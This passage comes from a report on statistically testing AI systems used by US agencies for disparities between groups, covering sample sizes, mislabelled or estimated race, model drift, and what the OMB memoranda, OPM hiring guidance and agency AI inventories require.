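Here p is the error rate, assumed to be the same in both groups, and d is the margin. Setting z₁ to 1.960 limits the chance of wrongly passing a model whose gap equals the margin to 2.5%. Setting z₂ to 0.842 gives a model with no gap an 80% chance of passing, which is the test's power. With a 5% error rate and a 2-point margin, n = 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 × (1.960 + 0.842)² / 0.02², or about 1,865 people per group. Halving the margin quadruples the number of people needed.

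Those figures assume that the true gap is zero. If it isn't, the test has to distinguish the true gap from the margin, so d becomes the distance between them, and the sample size needed grows quickly as that distance shrinks.

| Margin | True error rates | Eligible claimants needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 5% and 5% | 1,865 |
| 1 point | 5% and 5% | 7,460 |
| 2 points | 5% and 6% | 8,200 |
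| 2 points | 5% and 6.5% | 34,000 |

The July sample was therefore reasonable for a model with no gap, which would have had about a 96% chance of passing. If the true gap is the measured 1.5 points, the chance was about 13%. An agency that suspects a gap close to its margin would usually do better to improve the model than to pay for 68,000 reviews.

These are one-sided figures. The two-sided formula in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* raises the 1,865 to about 2,500.

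The formula counts only people who could suffer the error in question. For false positives these are honest claimants, who are plentiful, and for missed fraud they are fraudulent claimants. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) makes the same point about medical models: the number of actual cases in the smaller group limits a comparison of missed cases, whatever the group's total size. If a fraud model misses 40% of fraud, showing that the rates differ by less than 2 percentage points takes about 9,400 fraudulent claims per group. If 5% of claims are fraudulent, officers would have to review about 188,000 claims in each group to find them. That is more than most agencies could review, so they should be wary of promising a narrow margin on missed fraud.

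### Many groups and small groups

Most populations have more than two groups, so an agency could compare ten and publish only the three that look best. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) treats this as a form of p-hacking, which means running many analyses and reporting the convenient ones, and recommends the standard corrections for multiple comparisons. Those corrections need care here because they require stronger evidence before each test counts as showing a disparity. This reduces false alarms but also makes "no significant disparity" easier to report.

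Equivalence tests have the opposite problem, since a fair model with an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent comparisons has only an 11% chance of passing them all. To raise that to 80%, the agency would need about 3,750 people on each side of every comparison, twice the original number. It should plan for the larger sample, name the groups before the test and publish every result. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) describes a method by Cherian and Candès that repeatedly resamples the data to bound the results for many subgroups at once.

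A system's results can also look fine by race and by sex separately while it treats a subgroup such as Black women badly. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, tested several techniques for making models fairer on US census survey data. In 69.9% of the cases where a technique narrowed a gap by race or sex, results got worse on a measure that combined the two. The same pattern appeared in 55.0% of cases when Tomar reran the unadjusted model with a different random seed, so much of the apparent harm was noise.

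Some groups are too small to support a claim of no disparity. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) planted a 15-point gap in test data, and its method detected the gap in about 9% of runs when the subgroup had 5 people and about 95% when it had 120. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) notes that with only a few people, even the most extreme disparity may be inconclusive.

Even a very large dataset can contain too few relevant cases to support a claim of no disparity. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) studied 1.7 million operations at US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. Its first test of a model that predicts deaths after surgery compared the share of deaths the model caught among women and men. The interval for the gap ran from −22.5 to 21.5 percentage points. That test set held only about 2,600 operations on women, which would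 include fewer than 30 deaths at the overall death rate.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends labelling such groups "unresolved" and publishing their size, the raw gap, the interval and the smallest gap the test could have detected. An agency can collect more data or merge similar groups, though merging can hide a gap. If it still suspects harm, it has to look at other evidence, such as which details the model uses and how staff act on the model's output.

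### Fraud that nobody looked for

As *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) observes, fairness researchers often acknowledge that the records they treat as correct might be biased, but rarely measure the bias. The hypothetical agency had officers review a random sample. Many agencies would instead use their existing investigation files, which record only the fraud that somebody found.

That can hide a disparity. For example, two groups might each have 900 honest claimants and 100 fraudulent ones. The model flags 60% of the fraud in each group. It also flags 45 honest people in group A (5.0%) and 65 in group B (7.2%), a gap of 2.2 percentage points. Investigators have looked much harder at group B, and their files record 60 of its 100 frauds but only 20 of the 100 in group A. An analyst who relies on the files will count everyone else as honest.

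| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Honest people flagged | 45 | 65 |
| Unrecorded frauds flagged | 48 | 24 |
| Apparent wrong flags | 93 | 89 |
| Apparently honest people | 980 | 940 |
| Apparent false positive rate | 9.5% | 9.5% |

The gap has disappeared from the results, and a larger sample would only make the analyst more confident of the wrong answer. With different numbers, the same files could make a gap appear where none exists. *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions* (2022) likewise found that inaccurate labels can skew false positive rates against a group or make a model look fair.

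The record can be faulty in two ways. With label bias, it measures the wrong thing. *How to be fair?* (2024) describes a health system that used the cost of patients' care as a measure of how ill they were. With selection bias, some people's true status is never recorded. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) compares this to a university that learns only the grades of the students it admits.

The best remedy is to choose some claims at random, whatever the model's score, and investigate them fully. If an agency can't do that but knows each claim's chance of investigation, it can weight the results so that a claim with a 1-in-100 chance counts as 100 claims. A few rarely investigated claims can then dominate the result, so the interval gets much wider. Neither method works for a group of claims that the agency never investigates.

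### When the agency doesn't know who is in each group

Many agencies hold no data on race. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Data For Equity Report* (2023) reviewed 45 US federal agencies' equity plans and found that many agencies lacked the data to assess how equitable their programmes were to begin with. These agencies can try to obtain group labels in three ways.

The simplest way to get demographic data is to ask people. For a bias test, an agency needs to know the race only of the people in its sample, so a voluntary survey of a few thousand claimants might be enough. But those who answer may differ from those who don't. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions got too few answers to its optional questions to use the data. Asking may also do harm. According to The Tax Adviser's *Tax equity research lacks demographic data, GAO reports*, officials at the Internal Revenue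 Service (IRS), the US tax authority, feared that collecting demographic data directly "could significantly compromise voluntary compliance".

Another agency may already have the race data. GAO's *Tax Equity* (2022), a report by the US Congress's audit office, noted that the Census Bureau collects data on race that the IRS doesn't, although the law restricts sharing it. The Social Security Administration also has race data that people gave voluntarily when they applied for a Social Security number. TechTarget reports that researchers filled in missing race and ethnicity data in records from Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes, by linking them to confidential census data. When linking is legal, it seems the best option, provided the agency publishes the share of people it could match in each group.

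The third way is to estimate race from name and address. The usual US method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). For each race, it multiplies the share of people with the person's surname who belong to that race by the share of that race's national population who live in the person's neighbourhood, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose 60% of people with a surname are White and 40% are Black, and the neighbourhood contains 1 in every 100,000 White Americans and 6 in every 100,000 Black Americans. The products are 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 and 0.4 × 6 = 2.4, so BISG estimates the probability that this person is Black as 2.4/3.0, or 80%.

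BISG assumes that, among people of the same race, surname and neighbourhood are unrelated. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, give the counterexample of relatives who share a name and live near each other. BISG also relies on census data, and *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) explains that the census undercounts minorities and that its surname files omit many of their rarer names. *STRATA* (2025) cites overall accuracy in the low to mid 80s per cent, and research showing that BISG often misclassifies minority residents of affluent areas as White.

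Even at that level of accuracy, mistakes in the labels mix the groups together. Suppose a model's true false positive rates are 5.0% in group A and 7.5% in group B, so it breaches a 2-point margin. If 20% of the people labelled B really belong to A, and 5% of those labelled A really belong to B, the measured rates will be about 5.1% and 7.0%. The gap shrinks from 2.5 points to 1.9, and the model appears to stay within the margin the agency promised.

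That calculation assumes that labelling mistakes are unrelated to who gets flagged. They are often related, and the distortion can then be much worse. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) checked BISG against North Carolina's voter file, in which voters state their own race. The true gap between Black and White voters in Democratic registration was 54.6 percentage points. The most popular BISG method put it at 24.1, and the paper's own correction, BIRDiE, put it at 48.5. BIRDiE assumes that surname doesn't help predict the outcome once race, place and other recorded details are known. That would be false if a fraud model or its investigators reacted to foreign-sounding names.

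The error can exaggerate disparities as well as hide them. Xin and colleagues review mortgage studies in which BISG exaggerated disparities, and they found in their own analysis of car insurance prices that using estimated race could raise or lower the measured gap. An agency therefore can't assume that the true disparity is at least as large as the BISG estimate.

Using the probabilities is generally better than assigning each person to their most likely race. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) describes a working system that does this, but notes that errors in the probabilities can still affect the final result. Xin and colleagues also cite a proof that a disparity generally can't be determined as a single value from estimated race, only as a range. Researchers have used such ranges to study US tax audits. For an assurance claim, the agency should publish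 that range alongside the ordinary confidence interval, which covers only sampling error, and claim a pass only if both fit inside the margin. Where possible, it should also check the method on a subset of claimants who have stated their race.

In Tomar's study, hiding labels changed which fairness technique the audit recommended in 37.3% of comparisons, while rerunning the audit with full labels changed it in 53.8%. These figures are less reassuring about missing labels than they seem, because Tomar hid the labels only while building the models and restored them to measure the results, which an agency without labels can't do.

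### Different people and varying answers

A test also gives little evidence about people unlike those tested. Roy and colleagues describe a commercial model widely used to predict sepsis in US hospitals. Independent researchers found that it was much worse at distinguishing patients with sepsis from others than its developer had reported, and that it missed many cases. An agency that buys a model should therefore test it on the agency's own claims, even if the vendor's figures look good.

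*New Report*, from the US standards institute NIST, similarly distinguishes a language model's accuracy on a fixed set of test questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The two may differ, and estimates for the wider population need wider intervals because the test questions are themselves a sample. Agencies normally care about the wider population because future claimants' cases won't be in the test set.

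Language models pose another problem, because the same input can produce different answers. *evalci* (2026) reports that results from two tests of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two models. Repeating each case helps, but the repeats are not independent. Suppose an agency tests an assistant on 200 case files and runs each file 25 times, producing 5,000 answers. If answers to the same file have a correlation of 0.5, the usual correction divides the total by 1 + (25 − 1) × 0.5 = 13, so the 5,000 answers provide about as much information as 385 independent ones. Running each file 1,000 times would raise that only to about 400, so the agency should spend its money on more files.

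Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, shows a more honest way to count evidence. Models from five AI companies decided whether to invest in a start-up whose founder varied only by name, pronouns and university. Each full test ran 216 founder profiles 25 times, for 5,400 answers, but the statistical analysis treated the 36 names as the units of evidence. Prompt wording can also affect the results. *BiAxisBias* (2026) tests hundreds of prompt templates and still warns that its scores "are not fairness certifications".

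### When a result expires

Facchini repeated the test a year later. By then, the makers of two of the four original models had retired them, and a third was no longer available by the same route. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, still ran under the same dated name and received the same prompts. It still favoured founders from elite universities, but the effect was about four-fifths of its original size. Facchini cannot establish what had changed in the system running under that name. The companies promised between zero and six months' notice of changes, so a customer could not count on any of them to keep a model unchanged for the year an annual audit covers.

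A model that stays the same can also become less fair as the population changes. Davis and colleagues trained three models on Veterans Affairs operations from 2013 and checked them every quarter from 2014 to 2023. The gaps between groups changed, both in the original models and in versions that the researchers updated when accuracy slipped. Updating narrowed some gaps and widened others because the updates were designed to improve accuracy for patients as a whole, so an agency can't assume that retraining will fix a disparity.

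*Fairness Drift* (2026) points out that audit laws usually tie new tests to the calendar or to changes in the system, not to changes in the population. The invented claim has the same gap, since it expires after a year or when the model or cut-off changes. The agency could add a third trigger, such as a shift of more than a stated amount in the mix of claimants or in any group's flag rate. It can monitor both monthly without reviewing any claims. If it buys its model from a supplier, it should also record which version produced each answer, as Facchini recommends, and regularly repeat a small fixed test to catch unannounced changes.

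When the agency does retrain its model, it may want to claim that the new version is fairer. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, examine audits that run the old and new models on the same cases with known outcomes. They found that the method used to calculate the interval could affect its reliability, and that a more conclusive result was not necessarily more trustworthy. They want any such claim to include a justified method, a stated margin and results for each group.

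## What the US Office of Management and Budget requires agencies to test

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how federal agencies operate, instructs them on testing AI through numbered memoranda, which bind agencies but give the public no rights. The Biden administration set its rules in March 2024 in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or M-24-10 for short. The Trump administration replaced them in April 2025 with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025).

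Friedler and Selbst (2025) compared the two memos in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* and were struck mostly by how much stayed the same. (Friedler contributed to the Biden memo.) Both require an agency to apply a set of minimum practices to its most consequential AI or stop using it. But the later memo dropped the only instruction to compare groups of people.

| | M-24-10 (March 2024) | M-25-21 (April 2025) |
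|---|---|---|
| AI covered | "Rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI | One category, "high-impact" AI |
| Testing before use | In real-world conditions; results should show that benefits will follow and risks are under control | Must reflect expected real-world outcomes and identify expected benefits |
| Comparison between groups | Look for "significant disparities" in performance | None |
| Data about protected groups | Document it, and assess whether other data could act as a proxy | Describe it, when applicable |
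| Independent review | An office with no part in development reviews the impact assessment and test results | An employee with no part in development reviews the impact assessment |
| Repeat reviews | At least yearly, with new tests | Periodic |
| People affected | Notice of adverse decisions, human review and, in many cases, an opt-out | Human review and appeal, when appropriate |
| Deadline | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |
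| Measure, margin or sample size for disparities | None | None |

### What "significant disparities" left open

OMB's M-24-10 required agencies to assess whether rights-impacting AI performed significantly differently across demographic groups in real-world conditions. Rights-impacting AI meant AI that weighed heavily in decisions about a person's rights or access to services. Agencies had to mitigate disparities that led to unlawful discrimination or "harmful bias", or that reduced equity. The duty to stop using the AI was narrower and covered only risks of unlawful discrimination that the agency could not adequately mitigate. Under a more general clause, agencies had to stop if risks to rights exceeded "an acceptable level", which they set themselves.

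"Significant" could mean statistically detectable or large enough to matter. Under the first meaning, an agency could have avoided finding a disparity by testing fewer people. The second meaning required a threshold for how large a disparity had to be, which OMB didn't supply.

OMB's examples of performance were accuracy, precision and reliability in predicting outcomes. Two groups can differ on one of these and not on another. In the earlier example of two groups with fraud rates of 10% and 20%, the model's precision was the same in both, so an agency that compared precision would report no disparity. But its accuracy (the share of all claimants it classified correctly) was 92% in the first group and 84% in the second. OMB's examples did not include the false positive rate, which was more than twice as high in the second group.

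Still, the clause made agencies check for disparities. "We compared precision across racial groups and found no significant disparity" is a weak claim, but someone with the data could contradict it.

M-25-21 contains nothing equivalent. OMB now asks agencies to describe any information about protected classes in their data and to document potential effects on civil rights. They must also, "where feasible", monitor for adverse impacts, including those that may break civil rights law. An agency could meet these requirements without calculating an error rate for any group. M-25-21 doesn't prevent agencies from comparing groups, and a conscientious agency might decide that it can't detect unlawful discrimination without doing so.

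Friedler and Selbst think OMB probably meant to narrow the protection against discrimination when it cut text from the 2025 memo. The words "equity" and "bias" are gone completely. They allow that some of the cuts may have been tidying, since OMB also merged two categories into one and shortened the memo from about 14,700 words to 9,700. A smaller edit supports their view. In 2024, OMB's list of sources of risk included AI outputs that "have a discriminatory effect", which the 2025 list changed to outputs that "discriminate on the basis of a protected characteristic".

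### A narrower view of unlawful discrimination

The difference between those two phrases matters because of disparate impact, the doctrine that unjustified unequal effects can be unlawful even if nobody intended them. In Executive Order 14281 (2025), President Trump declared that disparate-impact liability violates the Constitution. Friedler and Selbst reply that this misstates current law. They also consider the doctrine much more important for algorithms than the rule against intentional discrimination, which seems right because a model can easily produce unequal results that nobody intended. The Justice Department's June 2026 opinion on the employment guidelines took the president's position.

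None of this changed the wording of M-25-21, but it may change how agencies apply it. Suppose monitoring shows that a model wrongly flags one group twice as often as another. An agency lawyer who accepts the administration's view could conclude that, without evidence of intent, the gap does not break civil rights law. The lawyer could then advise that OMB's instruction to apply "appropriate mitigations" requires none in this case.

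### What an agency could write

M-25-21 has seven minimum practices. For each of them, the table gives an invented statement that would arguably satisfy the text.

| Practice | Statement that would satisfy it | What would show the statement false |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment testing | "We tested the model on past claims and prepared a risk mitigation plan." | No test took place, or no plan exists |
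| Impact assessment | "We completed the assessment, an uninvolved colleague reviewed it and an official accepted the risk." | A required part or the signature is missing, or the reviewer helped to build the model |
| Ongoing monitoring | "We review the system periodically and have mitigated adverse impacts appropriately." | No reviews took place; nothing definite would refute "appropriately" |
| Training | "Operators receive sufficient periodic training." | An operator had none; "sufficient" is the agency's judgement |
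| Human oversight | "Human oversight is suitable for this use." | Nobody oversees the system; otherwise nothing definite |
| Appeals | "People can ask for a timely human review." | Someone asked and never got one; "timely" has no limit |
| Public feedback | "The public can comment through our website." | The website has no way to comment |

All seven are claims about process, and some include a vague judgement. An agency could truthfully make each of them about a model with a large disparity. OMB also requires fail-safes only "when practicable", appeals only "when appropriate" and feedback only "where appropriate". An agency that offers no appeal can therefore say that an appeal was not appropriate, and others could dispute only its reasons.

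The impact assessment comes closest to requiring a checkable claim. OMB wants the expected benefit "supported by specific metrics or qualitative analysis" and compared with the agency's existing process. An agency might write that the model will cut the median wait for a decision from 20 days to 12, which anyone with the records could later test. But OMB doesn't ask for a metric of unfairness, so an assessment that makes a falsifiable claim about speed could still make an unfalsifiable one about discrimination.

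The internal reviewer could help expose missing tests. OMB requires the reviewer to identify gaps, and the agency to keep the reviewer's comments on file and show them to the official who accepts the risk. If a reviewer wrote that nobody had compared error rates between groups, that official would at least have to accept the risk knowing about the omission. But OMB does not require agencies to publish the assessment. Agencies must document the practices and be ready to report on them to OMB, while the public sees mainly short answers in each agency's use-case inventory.

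### Why OMB leaves the choice to agencies

OMB gave some of its reasons in *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), a response to 208 written comments on the draft of M-24-10. When some commenters asked for an exhaustive list of risky uses, OMB replied that risk is "heavily context dependent" and that no list could cover everything the government does. Others wanted stricter rules on notifying people, and OMB called a "one-size-fits-all" requirement impractical because agencies make such varied decisions. It added that testing even a text-summarisation tool would differ significantly from one setting to another. OMB was discussing categories, notice and security approvals, but the same reasoning would apply to a government-wide margin.

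OMB also has limited capacity. Agencies reported more than 2,000 uses of AI in 2024, and Friedler and Selbst mention systems that detect invasive bullfrogs and assess veterans' risk of suicide. One technical office at OMB could not oversee them all. OMB needs requirements that its staff can check without knowing the field, and Friedler and Selbst think this necessarily produces rules about procedure instead of outcomes. So the process claims in the table may partly reflect what OMB can verify. Stanford RegLab (2023) praised the draft for striking a generally thoughtful balance between innovation and safeguards.

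In *Priorities for Office of Management and Budget Memorandum on Agency Use* (2024), which cites several groups' comments, the Center for Democracy and Technology called for detailed information on equity assessments. After the 2025 rewrite, Friedler and Selbst warned that a duty to mitigate "appropriately" lets officials claim compliance while stonewalling.

OMB's argument that AI systems vary is convincing against setting a single margin for all of them, since a margin that suits a bullfrog detector would be absurd for a model that predicts suicide. The argument is much less convincing against requiring each agency to choose a measure and a margin for its own system and publish them before the test. OMB staff could check that an agency had done this without any expertise in the system's subject. OMB came close to this requirement in M-24-10, where it asked for "quantifiable measures of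 positive outcomes" whenever quantification was feasible.

A stronger objection is that agencies have more reason to avoid the high-impact label the more work it brings, and they mostly decide for themselves whether it applies. Commenters also asked OMB to penalize agencies that failed to comply, including by placing conditions on their budgets. OMB said it had several ways to oversee agencies but would not commit to those penalties in advance.

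### Principal basis, pilots and waivers

Under M-25-21, AI is high-impact only if its output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on interests such as civil rights, safety or access to government services. OMB does not define "principal basis". It states that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, but notes in a footnote that AI can be part of a decision process in a high-impact area without being high-impact.

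The invented agency's model would probably qualify, because a flag suspends payment before any investigator looks at the claim. If the agency required an officer to approve each suspension, it could argue that the officer's judgement is the basis for the decision and that none of the minimum practices apply. But if the officer approved every suspension, the same honest claimants would still have their payments suspended.

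M-24-10 also had a principal-basis test, but OMB has since changed how the test applies to the list of uses it presumes to be consequential. Both versions of the list include federal hiring and fraud detection in government services. In 2024 the presumption covered AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome in a listed area, and an agency's chief AI officer could set it aside only after a documented risk assessment. The 2025 presumption covers only AI that already serves as a principal basis. Another official can now find that a listed use isn't high-impact and notify the chief AI officer in writing. The agency must still publish a summary of the finding and its justification, as far as law and policy allow.

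OMB now also exempts any pilot of "limited scale and duration" that the chief AI officer has certified. In 2024 it encouraged agencies to run pilots as the last stage of testing, with strong safeguards, but exempted only controlled tests and the evaluation of products an agency might buy. Under the new exemption, people should be able to opt in or out of a pilot "when possible", and the agency should apply the minimum practices "where practicable". OMB sets no maximum number of people or months, so the statement "this is a limited pilot" is very hard to refute. A more specific statement would be "this pilot covers at most 2,000 claims and ends on 30 June", which would be false if the pilot covered a 2,001st claim or was still running on 1 July.

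Waivers have stricter requirements than pilots, for which an agency need only track its certification internally. The chief AI officer may waive a practice for a particular system after finding in writing that following it would increase overall risk or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer cannot delegate this decision, must report it to OMB within 30 days and must recertify it every year. The agency must also publish a summary with its justification, so if it waives a bias test, it has to explain why in public. OMB added the annual certification and public summary after commenters in the 2023 consultation complained that chief AI officers would have too much discretion.

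### The personnel office's reading

In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, applied the principal-basis test to recruitment. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, concluded in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026) that AI used to support the evaluation of applicants is generally not high-impact. Such uses include screening résumés, checking eligibility and summarising candidates. Agencies remain responsible for their own decisions, and other hiring law still applies.

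OPM treats whatever justifies a decision as its basis. If an official independently reviews the evidence, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result, that work supplies "the decision's own justification", and the AI output is not a principal basis. If officials merely ratify what the AI produces, agencies must treat the use as high-impact. OPM applies this reasoning even to AI that scores and ranks candidates, provided an official can trace each score to the agency's scoring plan and the applicant's own answers.

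OPM's chief information officer explained the motive. According to Starr, in *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, agencies had been "overly cautious" and often assumed that any AI in hiring was high-impact. The government takes 87 days on average to hire someone, against a target of 80. In his example, the job requirements and the résumé determine whether an applicant qualifies, and AI that highlights the relevant lines only supports the decision.

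Quinn Anex-Ries of CDT welcomed the clear instructions but objected to the conclusion. In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026), he pointed out that a tool can have "a really significant impact on an outcome" and still not get the label. He called the evaluation of applicants the most striking example, since an AI's summaries and recommendations will pretty clearly affect who gets the job. He also noted that the label only requires safeguards, such as testing and monitoring, and doesn't ban a tool.

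OPM is mostly talking about what justifies a decision, and Anex-Ries about what causes it. An AI summary can cause a decision without appearing in its justification. Suppose the summary leaves out two years of an applicant's relevant work. The official then skims the file expecting an underqualified applicant, misses the same job and writes a rejection that cites only the résumé. The applicant would have got through without the AI.

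OPM partly anticipates this with one condition, that the original documents alone would have led the official to the same decision. If that were true in every case, most of Anex-Ries's objection would disappear. But a case file records what the official decided after seeing the AI output, so nobody can tell from the file what the official would have decided without it.

### How to check the human reviewer

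An agency could run an experiment to test whether its officials would reach the same results from the documents alone. Suppose AI recommends rejecting 1,000 applicants and officials overturn 10 of those recommendations. This 1% override rate might mean that the AI is excellent or that the officials are barely reading the applications. The agency then gives a random 200 of the 1,000 applications to other officials who can't see the AI's output, and they would have kept 16 of the applicants, or 8%. At that rate, independent reviewers would have kept about 80 of the 1,000, with a plausible range of roughly 40 to 120 given the small sample. Even the low end of that range is far above 10, so the agency could not honestly say that the results would be the same.

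Some of that difference might be ordinary disagreement between people, so the agency should also have two officials judge the same applications without AI and see how often they differ. Hiding the AI's output from reviewers, as the UK does with its benefit-advances model, is a simpler safeguard, but it would not work for a tool meant to summarise the file for them.

Time per case is easier to measure. An official who clears 400 applications in an eight-hour day spends 72 seconds on each, which is not enough to review a full application package. The measure is crude, because an official can leave a file open without reading it, but a very short time is strong evidence against careful review. It also exposes a tension between OPM's goals of using AI to make hiring faster and having officials consider the entire package. AI can save some time by finding the right page, but if review times fall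 sharply, the officials have probably stopped reading.

Agencies may not be able to keep a human in the loop. At a conference in October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, called the practice "untenable" after staffing and contract cuts. "We just don't have the resources anymore," he said (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). Rojas was talking about AI agents and network security, not hiring, and he would let agents work alone only with minimal privileges and strong risk management. A Customs and Border Protection official at the same event favoured keeping humans in the loop. Still, Rojas's remark is a good reason not to take human review on trust, because an agency short of staff has less time for it and more reason to use AI.

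OPM has already written half of a refuting condition. Its model wording for agencies promises to revisit a finding of "not high-impact" if audits show that the review controls "are not functioning as documented". The missing half is a number. An agency could write:

> From January to June 2027, officials will open the full application in at least 99% of cases where the AI recommends rejection. They will also catch at least 80% of the 200 errors we plant in its recommendations. If they miss either target, we will treat the tool as high-impact within 30 days.

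System logs would be enough to determine whether the agency kept the first promise, and a count would be enough for the second. The agency would have to correct the planted errors before they affected real applicants. It should also publish override rates by group, since officials might correct the AI's mistakes more often for some groups than others.

### Bias as ideological slant

When a federal agency describes a language model as "unbiased", it may be referring to political slant rather than to the treatment of different groups of people. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which concerns political slant in the large language models that agencies buy. The order counts "diversity, equity, and inclusion" among the ideological biases to exclude, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *In Bid to Ban “Woke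 AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025). The first of the order's two principles, "truth-seeking", requires models to be accurate and to acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires them to be nonpartisan and forbids developers from intentionally encoding partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

OMB turned the order into purchasing rules in December 2025 with M-26-04, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). New contracts for language models must include terms on compliance with the principles, and agencies should amend existing contracts where practicable. At a minimum, an agency must ask the vendor for four things:

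- an acceptable use policy
- a summary document, or "card", about the model, system or data
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles.

None of these minimum items has to include a test for political bias, although a card often includes some evaluation scores. Bias test results and the method used are only on a second list of items, which agencies may request if they decide they need more information. Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts to measure their model's political bias* reported that vendors would have to measure and disclose political bias, which overstates the minimum. Hickok (2026) criticised OMB for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

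A vendor's claim of neutrality is hard to refute in the order's own terms, because a slanted answer does not prove that a developer intended the slant. OMB suggests a better approach in its optional list, which is to test pairs of prompts on political topics. A vendor could make a proper result claim by sending a model 1,000 pairs of requests that differ only in the politician's party and stating that the refusal rates for the two parties differ by less than 2 percentage points. OMB sets no measure or margin here either, but it names a method, which it does not do for disparities between groups in M-25-21.

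M-26-04 expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. Until then, an agency could truthfully say that its benefits chatbot meets the federal "Unbiased AI Principles" even if nobody has checked whether it gives worse advice to older claimants.

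## What US agency inventories reveal about testing

Most of what the public can learn about these safeguards is in the agencies' AI use-case inventories, their published annual lists of how they use AI. President Trump ordered the first inventories in 2020, and Congress later required them by law. Each one is a spreadsheet with a row for every use, and OMB chooses the columns.

If the invented benefits agency had run its bias test before launch, it would choose "yes" in the column headed "Has pre-deployment testing been conducted for this AI use case?" It would give the same answer if the model had wrongly flagged 25% of group B instead of 6.5%.

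### The nine risk fields

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lists 23 general fields, covering matters such as a system's purpose, vendor and data, and nine more on risk. Agencies must complete the risk fields only for fully deployed high-impact AI. Seven of these are multiple-choice questions about pre-deployment testing, impact assessment, independent review, monitoring, operator training, fail-safes and appeals. The eighth, on consulting users and the public, lets agencies select every answer that applies. Only the ninth is free text, where agencies describe the system's potential impacts and how they identified them.

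The inventories have no field for a measure, a result, a sample size or the date of a test. Every "yes" therefore claims only that a process took place, and that process may be weaker than readers imagine. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, AI Analytics' tabulation of the 2025 data, lists "CAIO Review" as one of the answers agencies use, which presumably means that the agency's own chief AI officer did the review.

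The general fields don't fill the gap, because OMB asks for expected benefits, not measured ones. For example, the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) uses Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to medical appointments and writes the clinical notes. According to Air Force Times, VA says the tool reduces administrative work. VA can complete the form without reporting how many minutes the tool saves or how often a note records something that nobody said.

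OMB could fix much of this by adding a column for links to test reports. The form already has places for links to open data, privacy assessments and source code. Agencies that don't link to a report could enter each group's error rate and raw counts instead. Only deployed high-impact systems would need an entry, and agencies are supposed to have tested those anyway, which should ease any reasonable concern OMB has about paperwork.

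### What agencies had to answer in 2024

The previous year's form, in OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024), had 13 risk fields, two of them free text.

| | 2024 form | 2025 form |
|---|---|---|
| Uses covered | Rights-impacting or safety-impacting | High-impact and fully deployed |
| Testing | In "operational or real-world environments" | Before deployment |
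| Disparities between groups | Free text on steps taken | No field |
| Risks | Free text on key risks | Free text on potential impacts |
| Impact assessment, independent review, monitoring, appeals | Multiple choice | Multiple choice |
| Notice to people affected, and opt-out | Yes | No field |
| Whether the AI can act without a human | Multiple choice | No field |
| Operator training and fail-safes | No field | Multiple choice |
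| Consultation | Groups affected by the AI | End users and the public |
| Measure, result or sample size | No field | No field |

The biggest loss is the field on disparities, where agencies in 2024 had to describe what they had done to "detect and mitigate significant disparities" in performance across demographic groups. OMB was asking for steps, so an agency could answer without giving any numbers. But an agency that had never compared groups would have had to leave the field blank or answer evasively, and either would have been informative.

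The 2025 form mentions civil rights only in the multiple-choice question on monitoring. OMB kept a question about which demographic variables a model uses as inputs, but readers can learn little about disparities from the answer, as the case of nationality in the UK's benefit-advances model showed.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) disclosed little in the free-text boxes of its 2024 entries. Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* found that Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the DHS agency that polices the border, used the same paragraph for every rights- or safety-impacting system that had no extension of the compliance deadline. In it, CBP stated that "risks have been identified and mitigated" and that the details might be too sensitive to publish. Those systems made up a third of the department's deployed rights- and safety-impacting AI.

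The entry for ARGOS, which helps immigration analysts look for fraud by employers, was more open about risks and listed several, including that the system might not recognise sarcasm. But it described the remedy as "bias monitoring, fine-tuning data balancing, and statistical precision deviation monitoring". Just Security asked what bias the department was monitoring for and at what threshold.

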